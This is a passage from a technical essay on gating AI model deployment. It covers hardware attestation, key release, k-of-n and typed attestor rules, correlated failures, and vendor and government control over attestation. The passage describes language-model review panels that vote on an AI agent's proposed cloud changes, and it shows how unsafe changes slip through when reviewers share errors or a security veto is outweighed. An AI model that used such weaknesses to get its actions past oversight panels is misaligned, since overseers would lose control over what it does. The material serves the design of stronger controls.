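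The formula needs correcting before anyone could use it. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the rule approves a deployment when that score is above the minimum, which would favour dangerous systems. He presumably means a score that rises with safety, since elsewhere he treats a falling score as a problem.

Before scoring, the system checks that the developer has supplied every kind of evidence the policy requires. If something is missing, it refuses the application or sends it to a person, depending on the policy. Saparning lists "security attestations" among the possible evidence but doesn't name hardware reports. A hardware report would fit well at this stage because the hashes either match or don't, so a score from 0 to 100 wouldn't suit them.

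A successful applicant receives a signed certificate that lists the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date, and contains a hash of the full assessment record. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident or an unapproved change, and publishes each revocation so that insurers and customers can see it.

The certificate is enforced through law and insurance. An operator who continued after it was revoked could lose its liability cover, but the model would still run. Key release would prevent a restart, but a certificate can cover things no chip can measure, such as whether staff can overrule the model. The key service could combine the two by requiring a current certificate with the right hashes. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme, so nobody has shown that assessors could produce consistent scores, and a precise minimum score is of little value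 unless they can.

### Copies outside the gate

Key release can stop a deployment only if everyone who might run the model needs the key. The clinic's server needs it, but the developer probably doesn't, because it trained the model and is likely to have unencrypted weights on its own machines. If the key service refuses the clinic's request, the developer can still serve 7f3a from its own data centre. A regulator that wants to bind the developer would have to bring the developer's copies under the same control, including backups and the intermediate versions saved during training.

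Open-weight models are beyond this kind of control once they are released. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organizations holding the weights can change or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. A customer can still require attestation on its own servers, but it can't stop others from running the same model without attestation.

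A single theft of unencrypted weights, from any approved machine or from the developer's own storage, could permanently end the key service's control over that model. Changing the key afterward would protect only the copies that are still encrypted.

Approval by key release thus depends on ordinary security at every place that holds the weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, covering 31 routes of attack, to protect weights from organized criminals and insiders. It estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. An approver worried about a hostile state would probably need more protection than these controls provide.

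Customers can enforce the condition themselves, even if the model's weights are not secret. A clinic's software, for example, can refuse to send patient notes to any server without a valid attestation report and a current approval. This protects the clinic's patients however many other copies of the model exist, but it doesn't stop anyone who holds those copies from using them.

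## How attestors should count in a multi-party approval

If a key service waits for only one signed approval, whoever signs it decides alone. To avoid this, the service can use a *k-of-n rule*, releasing the key and letting the deployment go ahead only when at least k of n named attestors approve. For example, a vault that opens with any two of three managers' keys uses a 2-of-3 rule. Choosing k and n takes some care because several attestors can make the same mistake, and they may not all be answering the same question.

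### How many approvals are enough

Suppose several attestors each check whether model 7f3a reached the pass mark on test 90bd. Let *a* be the largest number of them who might approve when they should refuse, through error, dishonesty or a stolen key. Let *r* be the largest number who might refuse when they should approve, or not answer at all. The rule has to survive both:

- The a wrong approvals must not be enough by themselves, so k must be at least a + 1.
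- When r attestors refuse or stay silent, the other n − r must still be enough, so k can be at most n − r.

A suitable k exists only if a + 1 is no greater than n − r, which means that n must be at least a + r + 1. To survive one wrong approval and one refusal, an approver therefore needs three attestors and a 2-of-3 rule. With five attestors, the choices are:

| Approvals required (k) | Wrong approvals it survives | Refusals or silences it survives |
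|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Raising k by one protects against one more wrong approval and gives up protection against one refusal. Only a larger n improves both.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out similar limits for data copied onto n servers, of which up to f might be faulty in any way, including by giving false answers. If a reader accepts a value only when f + 1 servers report it, at least one of those servers must be correct. The same reasoning gives k ≥ a + 1.

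Malkhi and Reiter's systems need more servers than the formula above gives. If up to f attestors might err in either direction, a and r both equal f, and 2f + 1 attestors are enough. Malkhi and Reiter need more than 4f servers for ordinary data, and more than 3f for signed data that a server can't alter unnoticed. They need the extra servers because one person writes the data to one group of servers and someone else later reads it from another group. The two groups must overlap in enough correct servers for the reader to get the latest version. A key service that collects every verdict itself doesn't have this problem.

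The problem returns when an approver withdraws an approval. Suppose the regulator keeps its signed, dated list of current approvals on three servers, one of which may be faulty. A faulty server can't forge a signed revocation, but it can hide one by continuing to send out the old list. Since one server may not respond, the regulator can wait for only two servers to confirm an update, and the clinic can wait for only two to answer its query. Those two pairs may share only the faulty server, in which case the clinic may receive only the old list.

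With four servers, both can wait for three replies. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two servers, and at least one of those is correct, so the clinic sees the newest list. An approver might therefore need only three attestors to grant an approval but four servers to publish its withdrawal. (Later protocols get by with fewer servers.)

### Five test runs on three vendors' chips

The formula uses the number of failures, and a single cause can produce several. In a *correlated failure*, several approvers fail together because they depend on the same thing. The probabilities in the following example are invented for illustration.

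A regulator wants more confidence in the clinic's test result, so the auditor runs test 90bd again in five attested environments. Three use vendor A's chips, one uses vendor B's and one uses vendor C's. The regulator accepts the result if at least three environments sign a pass. Assume each vendor's root of trust has a 5 percent chance of failing in a way that lets someone forge passes from every machine with that vendor's chips.

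If each environment had its own independent root, a wrong approval would need at least three separate failures. The chance of exactly three, four or five failures adds up to:

`10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012`

But three of the five environments share vendor A's root. If that root fails, it can supply the three forged passes needed for approval. If it holds, B and C can supply only two. The chance of a wrong approval is therefore exactly 0.05, about 43 times higher than the calculation for independent roots suggests. When the machines from each vendor agree among themselves, a 3-of-5 rule always gives the same result as vendor A's machines, regardless of the runs on B's and C's chips.

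The relative error in the calculation grows as chips become more reliable. If each root failed with probability 0.01, five independent roots would lead to a wrong approval in about 1 in 100,000 cases, compared with 1 in 100 for the shared root.

Changing k doesn't solve the problem. Assume that each root also has a 5 percent chance of an outage that silences all its machines, perhaps because the vendor withdraws a certificate by mistake. The possible rules then perform as follows:

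| Rule | Chance of approving after a false result | Chance of refusing after a true pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 environments | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 environments | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 5 environments | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 of 5 environments | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 5 of 5 environments | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 vendors | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The formula shows why no threshold over the five environments works. Vendor A's root can cause three wrong approvals, so k must be at least 4. The same root can also cause three silences, so k can be at most 2. The auditor could add two runs on other vendors' chips and require four passes out of seven. It would be cheaper to count vendors instead of environments and require two of the three. A wrong approval then needs two roots to fail:

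`3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007`

That is about six times worse than five independent roots would have given, because there are only three. A 4-of-5 rule has a slightly lower chance of wrong approval than a rule requiring two of three vendors, but only because four passes are impossible without vendor A. This gives A a veto, and most of the 4-of-5 rule's wrong refusals come from A's outages.

Counting attestors by vendor protects only against failures confined to one vendor. All five environments run the same test code, so if that code gives full marks to blank answers, the regulator will receive five valid signatures on the same wrong score.

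### Listing what can fail together

Malkhi and Reiter allow for correlated failures by replacing the number f with a *fail-prone system*, a list of sets of servers that could all be faulty at the same time. They suggest grouping servers that are in the same place, belong to the same administrator, or run identical hardware and software. Where the groups don't overlap and only one can fail at a time, they treat each group as a single "super-element", as the regulator did by counting vendors.

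The groups may also overlap, and then counting vendors may not be enough. An approver can still test a proposed rule by checking two things for every set on the list:

- The attestors in the set can't meet the rule by themselves.
- The attestors outside the set can meet the rule without them.

Suppose one cloud operator hosts both the third environment, on vendor A's chips, and the fourth, on vendor B's, and could falsify or disconnect either. The list now has three sets: environments 1, 2 and 3 (vendor A), environments 3 and 4 (the operator), and environment 5 (vendor C). The regulator requires two of three vendors but hasn't yet decided when A's three runs should count as a pass. The choice determines how much power the operator has:

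| When vendor A counts as passing | Can the operator force approval? | Can the operator block approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of its runs passes | Yes, with false passes for A and B | No, because A and C still pass |
| All three runs pass | No, because it controls only B's result | Yes, because only C still passes |
| At least two runs pass | No, because it controls only B's result | No, because A and C still pass |

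Only the last version survives a failure of any one vendor or of the operator. Two simultaneous failures could still defeat it, so an approver who thinks that is likely should add the combined sets to the list.

This check is reliable only if the list is complete. If vendors B and C both depend on a component that the regulator doesn't know about, the rule will pass the check and still fail in practice.

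Some evidence on how much correlation matters comes from AI models used as reviewers. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe a panel of language models that votes on changes an AI agent wants to make to a company's cloud systems, such as deleting old backups. They ran five trials on each of 120 unsafe changes that they had not used to tune the panel. A single model reviewing its own proposal approved the change in 18.5 percent of trials. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0 percent, and a panel of different models with different roles approved 0.3 percent, or about two of 600.

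The margins of error for the single reviewer and the uniform panel overlap, so the small difference between them doesn't show that extra votes do harm. A simulation by He and Yu isolates the effect better by varying how closely the reviewers' errors coincide, from unrelated (a correlation of 0) to identical (a correlation of 1). Unsafe approvals rose from 4.9 to 21.0 percent for the uniform panel and from 0.1 to 8.4 percent for the mixed one.

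The test cases came from templates, and He and Yu labelled them themselves, so the exact rates may not carry over to real systems. They also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that independently developed versions of a program can still fail together. Chips from different makers could likewise share a weakness.

He and Yu estimate correlation from reviewers' past mistakes and do not put two reviewers on the same panel if their errors coincide too often. They concede that comparing pairs can miss a cause that affects three or more reviewers at once. An approver will rarely have enough recorded chip failures to calculate a correlation, so a list of shared dependencies is more practical for chips.

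### Keeping different questions apart

So far, every attestor has answered the same question. Now suppose the clinic asks four attestors about its deployment and requires three approvals. The chipmaker, the cloud operator and the verification service each confirm that the machine is genuine. The safety evaluator refuses because the model sometimes invents a dose. With three approvals, the clinic deploys the model, even though the only attestor that examined its answers rejected it.

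The rule failed even though none of the four attestors made a mistake, because the k-of-n formula assumes that all n attestors answer the same question. The chipmaker's approval was correct, so it doesn't count toward the number of wrong approvals, a, and no choice of a protects against it. Requiring all four approvals would have stopped the deployment, but it would also let an outage at any of the other three parties stop a safe deployment.

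Accountants and security engineers call the remedy *separation of duty*. Under it, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also authorize the payment, and ten clerks who have checked the invoice can't stand in for the manager who authorizes it. The vault's managers, by contrast, are interchangeable, because any two are enough. An approval rule for AI needs to treat attestors for the same question as interchangeable and set a separate requirement for each question.

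Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues reach a related conclusion about public control of AI in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). They divide AI development into separate decisions, starting with whether to use AI in a given setting at all, and suggest that the same group may deserve a different weight in each.

A *typed* approval rule sorts the attestors by the kind of judgement they make. It permits deployment only if every kind reaches its own threshold. For the clinic, it might look like this:

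| Question | Who can answer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did model 7f3a pass test 90bd? | Test environments on three vendors' chips | 2 of 3 vendors |
| Has the clinic's server loaded 7f3a and serving code c41e? | The verifier that checks the server's report | Matching hashes |
| Is the test suitable, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Three independent medical evaluators | 2 of 3 evaluators |
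| May the clinic use a model for this purpose? | The regulator | The regulator's approval |

A fourth vendor's test run can strengthen the first row, but it can't make up for a missing evaluator in the third. Within each row, the number of attestors must still be at least a + r + 1. The regulator's row has only one attestor, so it can tolerate no errors in either direction. The clinic may have to accept this, because no other body can grant legal permission.

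Each added row adds another chance of a wrong refusal. If three rows each used a 2-of-3 rule with the 5 percent error rates from the earlier example, each row would wrongly refuse 0.7 percent of sound deployments, and the three together would refuse about 2.2 percent.

Adding rows to the table also gives less protection than their number suggests. If a deployment's only fault is an unsuitable test, the server's hashes match, the model did pass, and the regulator has no legal reason to object, so only the medical evaluators would have grounds to block it. Strong attestors in other rows can't compensate for weak evaluators, so the approver has to choose enough competent attestors for each question separately.

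The approver should also check the whole table for shared failures. If the auditor tested 7f3a only on vendor A's chips, and the clinic's server also uses them, anyone who broke that vendor's root could forge both the test record and the serving record. The hashes would match, and two rows that appear separate would fail together. A cloud operator that owns one of the medical evaluators would likewise have a say in two rows, so the approver could limit each organization to answering one question.

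### How software-release tools count attestors

Companies already use tools with automatic approval rules to control which programs run on their servers. In these tools, an attestor usually signs to say that a program has passed some check, without any hardware report. The documentation for two of these tools shows how easily their rules for counting attestors can differ from what an approver intended.

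Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks a *container image*, a program packaged with the files it needs, before a group of servers may run it. The administrator lists the attestors whose signatures a rule requires, according to Google Cloud's *Policy YAML reference*. Its *Example policies* says that a deployment "is blocked if all attestors have not signed", which could mean that one signature is enough. Google Cloud's programming reference says more clearly that the rule allows a deployment if all the listed attestors have valid attestations for every image in it.

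This is an n-of-n rule, and the documented policy format has no field for a lower threshold. With three attestors, two wrong approvals aren't enough to allow a deployment, but a single refusal blocks it. Google's example lists attestors named "secure-build" and "prod-qualified", which suggests one for how the program was built and another for whether it is ready for use. Set up this way, the tool applies a typed rule with one attestor for each question. Requiring "two of three evaluators" would take another program that counts the evaluators' votes and signs the result as a single attestor, which would leave that program to decide alone.

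Other settings can remove the requirement. An administrator can exempt images by name, replace the default rule for one group of servers, or choose a "dry run" mode that records violations but lets the program run. According to Google's description of the service, it admits every image if a project has no policy. An approver who relies on such a tool therefore needs to review the list of attestors, these settings, and who can change them.

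Kyverno, an open-source tool that enforces rules on servers running containers, supports thresholds. *Verify Images Rules*, from its version 1.12 documentation, describes a `count` setting that specifies how many of the listed entries must verify. If the administrator leaves it out, all of them must. A 2-of-3 rule therefore needs three entries and a `count` of 2.

A more recent sample policy from Kyverno has a count of 1 and a single key. This is safe as it stands, but if an administrator adds a second attestor's key for extra security and forgets to change the count, either key alone will be enough, which makes a wrong approval easier. If the policy left out the count, both signatures would be required.

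The sample policy applies the count to one group of entries within a longer list, so an administrator could apparently set up a separate group for each kind of judgement. The administrator should test this first by leaving out one group's signatures and confirming that Kyverno refuses the image. Kyverno also counts entries even if their keys belong to the same company or are stored on the same vendor's chips. To count roots instead, the approver has to work out which keys depend on each other and write the list accordingly.

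### Two designs with typed evaluators

He and Yu published two voting designs in 2026. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposed the Distributed Trust Framework, and the panel they tested followed a month later. Both designs control what AI agents may do to cloud systems, but the same voting rules could apply to approving a model.

The Distributed Trust Framework sorts evaluators into classes. Some check written policy, some the current state of the system, and others the risk or a simulation of the outcome. One class refers cases to a person. Each evaluator sees the same structured proposal and can approve, reject or abstain. The rule has three possible results:

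1. It rejects the proposal if an evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if the total number of rejections reaches a set limit.
2. Otherwise, it approves the proposal if there are enough approvals.
3. In all other cases, it *escalates* the proposal, for example by sending it to a person for review.

The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes. For protected resources, the evaluators that check the system's state and the one that refers cases to people also have a veto.

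Requiring approvals from several classes of evaluator is weaker than specifying which classes must approve. Two policy evaluators, the risk evaluator and the simulation evaluator provide four approvals from three classes, so a high-risk change could pass without approval from an evaluator that had checked the current state of the system. He and Yu let administrators make particular classes mandatory and escalate a proposal when one is missing. An approver of AI models should use that option for the safety evaluator.

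Semantic Quorum Assurance, the later design, adds up scores instead of counting approvals. Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and a weight based on its past reliability. The system multiplies each approving reviewer's weight by the estimated probability that its verdict is right, then adds the products. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A reviewer in a critical role can veto the change only if its estimated confidence is high enough.

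Weighting votes by confidence again combines answers to different questions into one score. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers, each with a weight of 1, approve a change with a confidence of 0.9. Their total is 2.7, which passes the threshold of 2.5. The security auditor rejects the change with a confidence of 0.6, but a veto needs 0.8. The change goes ahead even though the only reviewer responsible for security opposed it. A typed rule would have required the security auditor's approval regardless of the other votes.

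| | Distributed Trust Framework | Semantic Quorum Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Approvals, from a minimum number of classes | Weight times confidence, added across all roles |
| Effect of a critical evaluator's rejection | Always blocks, if the evaluator has a veto | Blocks only at high confidence |
| Effect of a critical evaluator's silence | Doesn't block by itself, unless the class is mandatory | Blocks, because every selected reviewer must sign |
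| Protection against shared failures | Different classes of evaluator | A limit on the measured correlation between any two reviewers |

The row on silence shows that a veto and a required approval are different powers. Under the Distributed Trust Framework's formula, disabling an evaluator that holds a veto also removes its objection. If the evaluator's approval were required, disabling it would stop the change.

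He and Yu tested the Distributed Trust Framework on 10,000 synthetic requests, and it blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. They say this shows the prototype enforced its own rules, not that the rules would suit every real case. Their comparison with a single evaluator is more informative. Relying on one evaluator would have let through 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator outputs.

For the later design, He and Yu also removed one feature at a time. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 3.7 percent without vetoes and to 14.8 percent when all reviewers had the same general role. These results, which they describe as preliminary, suggest that giving reviewers different things to look for mattered more than giving some of them a veto.

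### Whether hardware should have a veto

Under the clinic's typed rule, a wrong hash from the server blocks deployment even if every other attestor approves, which gives hardware evidence a veto. The main reason for the veto is that the medical evaluators who approved 7f3a have made no claim about 2b08, and they can't tell from their own work which file the server loaded.

The case against giving an attestor a veto is that anyone who can stop its report can then block the deployment. A vendor outage, a withdrawn certificate or an attack on the verification service would block a model that every evaluator considers safe. A competitor or hostile government might find such an attack easier than persuading several evaluators to refuse approval.

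The clinic's server also can't spread this risk the way the test runs did. It has one maker's processor and probably another maker's GPU, and the clinic needs both reports because they cover different parts of the machine. With the 5 percent figures used earlier, the chance that at least one of the two roots has an outage is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent, and the chance that at least one can produce a false report is the same. A spare server with other makers' chips would reduce the effect of outages, but whichever server processes the patient notes still depends on its own makers for an accurate report.

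Changing the approval rule from two of three vendors to four of five environments gives vendor A a veto. Based on the numbers from the five test runs, this lowers the chance of a wrong approval by about 0.24 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrong refusal by about 4.5 percentage points. If false and true results were equally common, the change would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did at least 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If only one result in ten were false, it would have to do at least 171 times as much harm. A regulator might accept that ratio for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for one that summarizes patient notes.

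These arguments support a veto when a valid report shows the wrong weights, but not for every hardware problem. If no report arrives, the rule should be to withhold approval and escalate the case, so that people can find out why and decide whether other evidence is good enough. If a vendor announces a weakness in a chip that otherwise passes every check, security evaluators should hold a separate vote on how serious it is.

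## How one vendor or attestor can come to control approvals

A hardware veto also gives power to companies that the approver never named as attestors. The clinic's rule names a verifier that checks the server's report, but not the company that certified the server's chips or the one that publishes the list of acceptable firmware. Either company could stop the deployment or let through a server that should have failed.

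### Four powers over a result

The parties behind a report can hold four different powers:

- *Forging* is producing a pass for a machine that should fail.
- *Withholding* is refusing, or failing, to give a pass to a machine that deserves one.
- *Defining* is deciding which chips, firmware and software count as acceptable.
- *Observing* is seeing who asks for a check, when, and for which machine.

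Anyone who can forge, withhold or define a required result without another party's agreement is a *single point of control*. Seeing who requests a result doesn't change it by itself, but it allows more selective withholding. A company that can tell its customers apart can refuse a competitor without refusing everyone else.

A wrong approval can result from a forged report or from a vendor's mistake in defining which firmware is good. A forged report is false. For example, it might list the weights as 7f3a while the server runs 2b08. If a vendor adds faulty firmware to its list of good versions, the report is accurate but the list is wrong. An investigator can find that mistake by examining the listed firmware, but may never find a well-made forgery.

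### Custody of the manufacturer's keys

The chip's maker is the first party with the power to forge attestation reports. Z explains that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle sign a valid report with any measurements, without having the chip. She considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Locking the private key inside the device doesn't protect against someone who controls a certifying key, because they can certify a key of their own. NVIDIA lists three levels of certifying key in its documentation for the security chip in its network switches. The last column of the table follows from how certificate chains work and isn't NVIDIA's assessment.

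| Certifying key | How NVIDIA holds it | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | In a central NVIDIA service | Create a complete chain for invented devices |
| Intermediate | At NVIDIA's headquarters | Certify an invented factory |
| Factory | Several for each manufacturing facility | Certify invented devices that appear to come from that factory |

The factory keys are probably the most exposed, since there are more of them and factories use them for every device. But if someone misused one, NVIDIA could revoke that factory's certificates without revoking the others. If someone misused the root key, every device certified under it would be in doubt. NVIDIA may hold the keys for its GPUs differently.

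A customer usually can't replace the manufacturer's authority with its own. NVIDIA doesn't support outside attestation certificates on some of its security chips. However, its ConnectX-8 network card accepts a customer's certificate chain alongside NVIDIA's, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so the restriction on the other chips looks more like a design choice than a technical necessity.

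### Who holds which power

Suppose a separate cloud company owns the clinic's server, which has an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The clinic uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier, and the model's developer runs the key service. According to Intel (2026), Trust Authority checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier.

| Role | Holder | Forging | Withholding | Defining | Observing |
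|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the chip's key | Intel and NVIDIA | Yes, if it keeps or leaks a copy | No, once the chip is sold | No | No |
| Certificate authority | Intel and NVIDIA | Yes, by certifying a false key | Yes, by revoking a certificate | Which chips are genuine | Yes, if verifiers ask it about certificates |
| Publisher of reference values | Intel and NVIDIA for firmware, the developer for serving code | No | Yes, by withdrawing a value | Which versions are good | Yes, when verifiers download values |
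| Verifier service | Intel, with NVIDIA for the GPUs | Yes, by signing a false result | Yes, by refusing or going offline | In part, through its default rules | Yes |
| Cloud operator | The cloud company | Not unless it makes the chip or runs the verifier | Yes, by switching off the server | In part, by choosing which machines to offer | Yes |
| Key service | The developer | In effect, by releasing the key without a pass | Yes, by keeping the key | Not unless it also writes the policy | Yes |
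| Author of the release policy | The developer, unless the approver takes this over | No | Yes, by requiring a value that no machine has | Yes, for the whole decision | No |

Intel and NVIDIA each appear in the first four rows, so each holds all four powers over its own chips. Their powers to forge have different effects. The processor's report contains the hash of the weights, so a false report certified by Intel could identify the wrong model even if the attached GPU evidence were genuine. NVIDIA couldn't change that hash, but it could conceal altered GPU firmware.

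Cloud companies have an easily overlooked power to define which machines are acceptable. The Trusted Computing Group explains that an operator's verifier also checks whether an approved vendor made a machine and whether it is in the expected data centre. Customers can't see most of the records behind these checks. They may have some protection if the chipmaker and the operator are separate companies, because the two would have to collude, but they lose it when a cloud company makes its own chips.

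An approver who counts signatures could easily miss the concentration in the table. A sample result in Intel's guide shows what stands behind a pass for one GPU:

1. The GPU signs its report with a key that NVIDIA certified.
2. NVIDIA signs two sets of reference values, one for the driver and one for the GPU's start-up firmware.
3. NVIDIA's certificate service confirms three certificates, one for the report and one for each set of values.
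4. NVIDIA's verifier signs the overall result.

That makes seven signed items, all of which depend on NVIDIA. Intel adds an eighth signature when it issues its own token. But Intel's service only checks that NVIDIA's result is authentic and copies it into the token, so the signature isn't an independent check of the GPU. Counting the eight separately would repeat the regulator's mistake with the three test environments that shared one root.

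The clinic could also move the GPU check off NVIDIA's servers by using a local verifier from Intel, which would end the need to contact NVIDIA's verifier for every report. But Intel says the local version still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA would no longer sign the result, but it would still decide which firmware counts as good and could still revoke a certificate.

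### What the contracts add

Some of these powers come from contracts and account rules. NVIDIA (2026) requires a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing products, including the attestation services. It can audit a customer's usage records, normally no more than once a year. A dispute over fees could therefore put a deployment at risk even if its chips are sound.

The same terms allow NVIDIA to collect the IP address behind a request and information that uniquely identifies the GPU. NVIDIA says it collects this data for operation, security and troubleshooting, and promises to delete it when it is no longer needed. Even so, the requests could reveal when a developer starts a new group of servers and roughly how large it is. They might also reveal an inspection that a regulator wanted to keep secret.

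Others have more limited access. NVIDIA (2025) offers the services free for research but not for production, and users need its written approval to use the output to develop competing products. An evaluator hired by a rival chipmaker to compare it with NVIDIA might need NVIDIA's permission.

NVIDIA announced in a separate notice that users would need an account key from August 2025, but also that requests without one would be slowed down. Intel's guide from June 2026 suggests that these requests are slowed rather than refused, since it warns of slow or interrupted service without a key. NVIDIA also lets anyone list the identifiers of its reference values without logging in. A clinic without an account could probably still check a server occasionally, but it would be unwise to depend on that for a service that has to run all day.

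Under NVIDIA's current terms, a cloud company that offers these products may not stop its customers from using them directly from NVIDIA. The clinic can therefore check a stored result against the original instead of trusting the cloud company's copy. This limits the cloud company's power and makes NVIDIA more central.

### How control arises without bad intent

One supplier may sell most of the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes leading AI chips as essentially all designed by NVIDIA and manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. If developers buy nearly all their chips from one company, an approver who requires a valid attestation makes that company's signature compulsory, perhaps without noticing.

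An operator can also depend on a supplier through an intermediary. If NVIDIA's verifier is slow or offline, Intel Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token for the clinic's server. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the clinic then has to start the check again. The clinic may have chosen Intel's service and have no contract with NVIDIA.

Even ordinary usage limits can become a form of withholding. Intel allows 1,000 requests to its verifier every five minutes, or 200 a minute. If that limit applies to a whole company, and each server needs one request a minute, as Spina and colleagues propose, the company can keep at most 200 servers on schedule. Any additional servers would miss checks even if nothing was wrong with them.

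Certificates also expire. Jun Kimura of Datachain asked Intel whether, before 21 May 2025, it would replace the certificate it used to sign information about acceptable chip firmware. His company's system checked every expiry date strictly, so it could have rejected healthy machines if Intel had been late. Intel replied that it had just issued a new certificate. Similar dates are approaching for the clinic. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's own certificate lasts until the year 9999, but the certificates for the two sets of reference values expire in October and December 2027.

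Someone has to decide when firmware without the latest security fixes stops being acceptable. Intel does this through a process it calls TCB Recovery, in which its attestation information starts to show whether a machine has those fixes. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* warns that even a fully updated machine may not get the answer "UpToDate", because some of its settings may be less secure than others. Such a machine would fail a strict rule that accepts only "UpToDate".

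The timing is also Intel's decision. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, Sahira_Intel told customers that Intel would delay enforcing one set of fixes and aimed to start by 18 April 2023. The notice cites feedback from partners and faults in some of the affected products. Waiting was reasonable if the fixes could break working machines. The delay postponed failures for some customers, but those who wanted to reject unpatched machines sooner couldn't yet use Intel's attestation service to do so.

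### When a government gives the order

A government could order a vendor to use any of the four powers: to certify a false key, revoke a foreign company's certificates, add altered firmware to its list of good versions, or hand over records of who asked for checks. Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. A customer who sees only an unexplained hash could not tell that the software was compromised, because the hash would correctly describe the compromised program.

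Neither Trusted Computing Group nor Z cites a case of a government ordering a false attestation. There is better evidence that governments influence chipmakers in general. Gomes describes an August 2025 arrangement in which the United States allowed NVIDIA and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a use of commercial leverage he calls legally contested. The arrangement didn't concern attestation, but it shows how much a chipmaker's business can depend on its government's permission. A government with that much leverage might get cooperation without issuing an order.

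According to Z, it would probably be unacceptable for an international agreement to rely only on vendors from one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in the United States. A regulator elsewhere may therefore have reason to group the clinic's two chipmakers on the list of things that can fail together. Buying AMD processors instead of Intel ones would protect against a mistake at Intel, but not against a US government order that applied to both companies.

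### Three precedents outside AI

Intel's older attestation service shows how a vendor can withhold verification. Intel ran the service, which checked reports from processors with Software Guard Extensions, and shut it down on 2 April 2025, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. Intel said that many of the products that used the service were no longer supported, and that newer products used only a different scheme. A machine limited to the old scheme might still have worked perfectly, but its owner could no longer have Intel verify its reports.

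Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave customers advance notice and named two alternatives, both Intel's own. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel also announced a six-month extension, to April 2026, for two old versions of Intel's certificate service. These are ordinary decisions about which products to support. But if a public approval rule had required a verdict from the discontinued service, Intel's product schedule would also have set the date by which the rule had to change.

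Under the newer scheme, data-centre customers could run a verifier themselves, so Intel no longer had to sign each result or see each request. According to Intel, customers had moved to the scheme because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. But Intel still certified the chips and published the information about acceptable firmware, which is why Kimura had to ask Intel for a new certificate.

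Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates show how a vendor can have the power to define which software is accepted. Secure Boot, a feature of ordinary PCs, checks the signatures on start-up software and blocks software that isn't accepted. Measured boot only records what loads. Secure Boot has two main lists, one of accepted signers and programs and one of rejected ones. Microsoft (2025) explains that anyone with a certain type of key can change both lists. Microsoft has such a key on Windows PCs, and the PC's manufacturer may have one too.

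Microsoft's certificates affect its competitors' start-up software as well as its own. All Windows devices with Secure Boot originally carried the same set of Microsoft certificates from 2011. The certificate for changing the lists of allowed and blocked start-up software expired on 24 June 2026. The one for other companies' start-up software expired three days later, and the one for Windows' own boot loader expires on 19 October 2026. Microsoft staff called these dates "hard deadlines".

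Microsoft says that after the deadlines, a device without the new certificates will still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including new entries on the list of rejected software. This failure is less severe than the one Kimura feared because the two systems treat expiry differently. An approver who writes a rule for AI should therefore decide in advance what happens when a certificate expires, or the verifier's programmers will decide for them.

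The third precedent is Google's Play Integrity, a service that Android apps can use to check whether a phone and its software are genuine. GrapheneOS is an alternative, security-focused version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* objects that some apps use Play Integrity to lock out GrapheneOS users, even though the system keeps Android's standard protections and adds to them. According to the guide, the only reason is that GrapheneOS doesn't license Google's package of mobile services.

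GrapheneOS is a party to the dispute, and Google might explain its criteria differently, but the technical part of the complaint is useful whatever Google's motive. Android also has a standard hardware attestation, which an app's developer can check without Play Integrity. The developer can then add GrapheneOS's keys to its own list of accepted systems. A bank that uses Play Integrity instead of checking the hardware attestation gives Google the power to define a genuine phone. Banks may each choose Play Integrity because it is convenient, but together they give Google control over which phones are accepted, without anyone having voted for it.

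Even the alternative depends on Google. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers not to fully trust a report unless its certificate chain ends at Google's root key, and GrapheneOS accepts that developers must regularly download Google's list of revoked keys. The bank would again decide which software is acceptable, but Google could still certify a false key or revoke a real one.

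Adding a rival attestor doesn't necessarily keep commercial interests out of approvals. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy-focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS also opposes a European alternative to Google's check, objecting that it would let companies that sell phones decide which operating systems may run apps. Those companies would also have a commercial interest in which systems are approved.

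### The case for concentration

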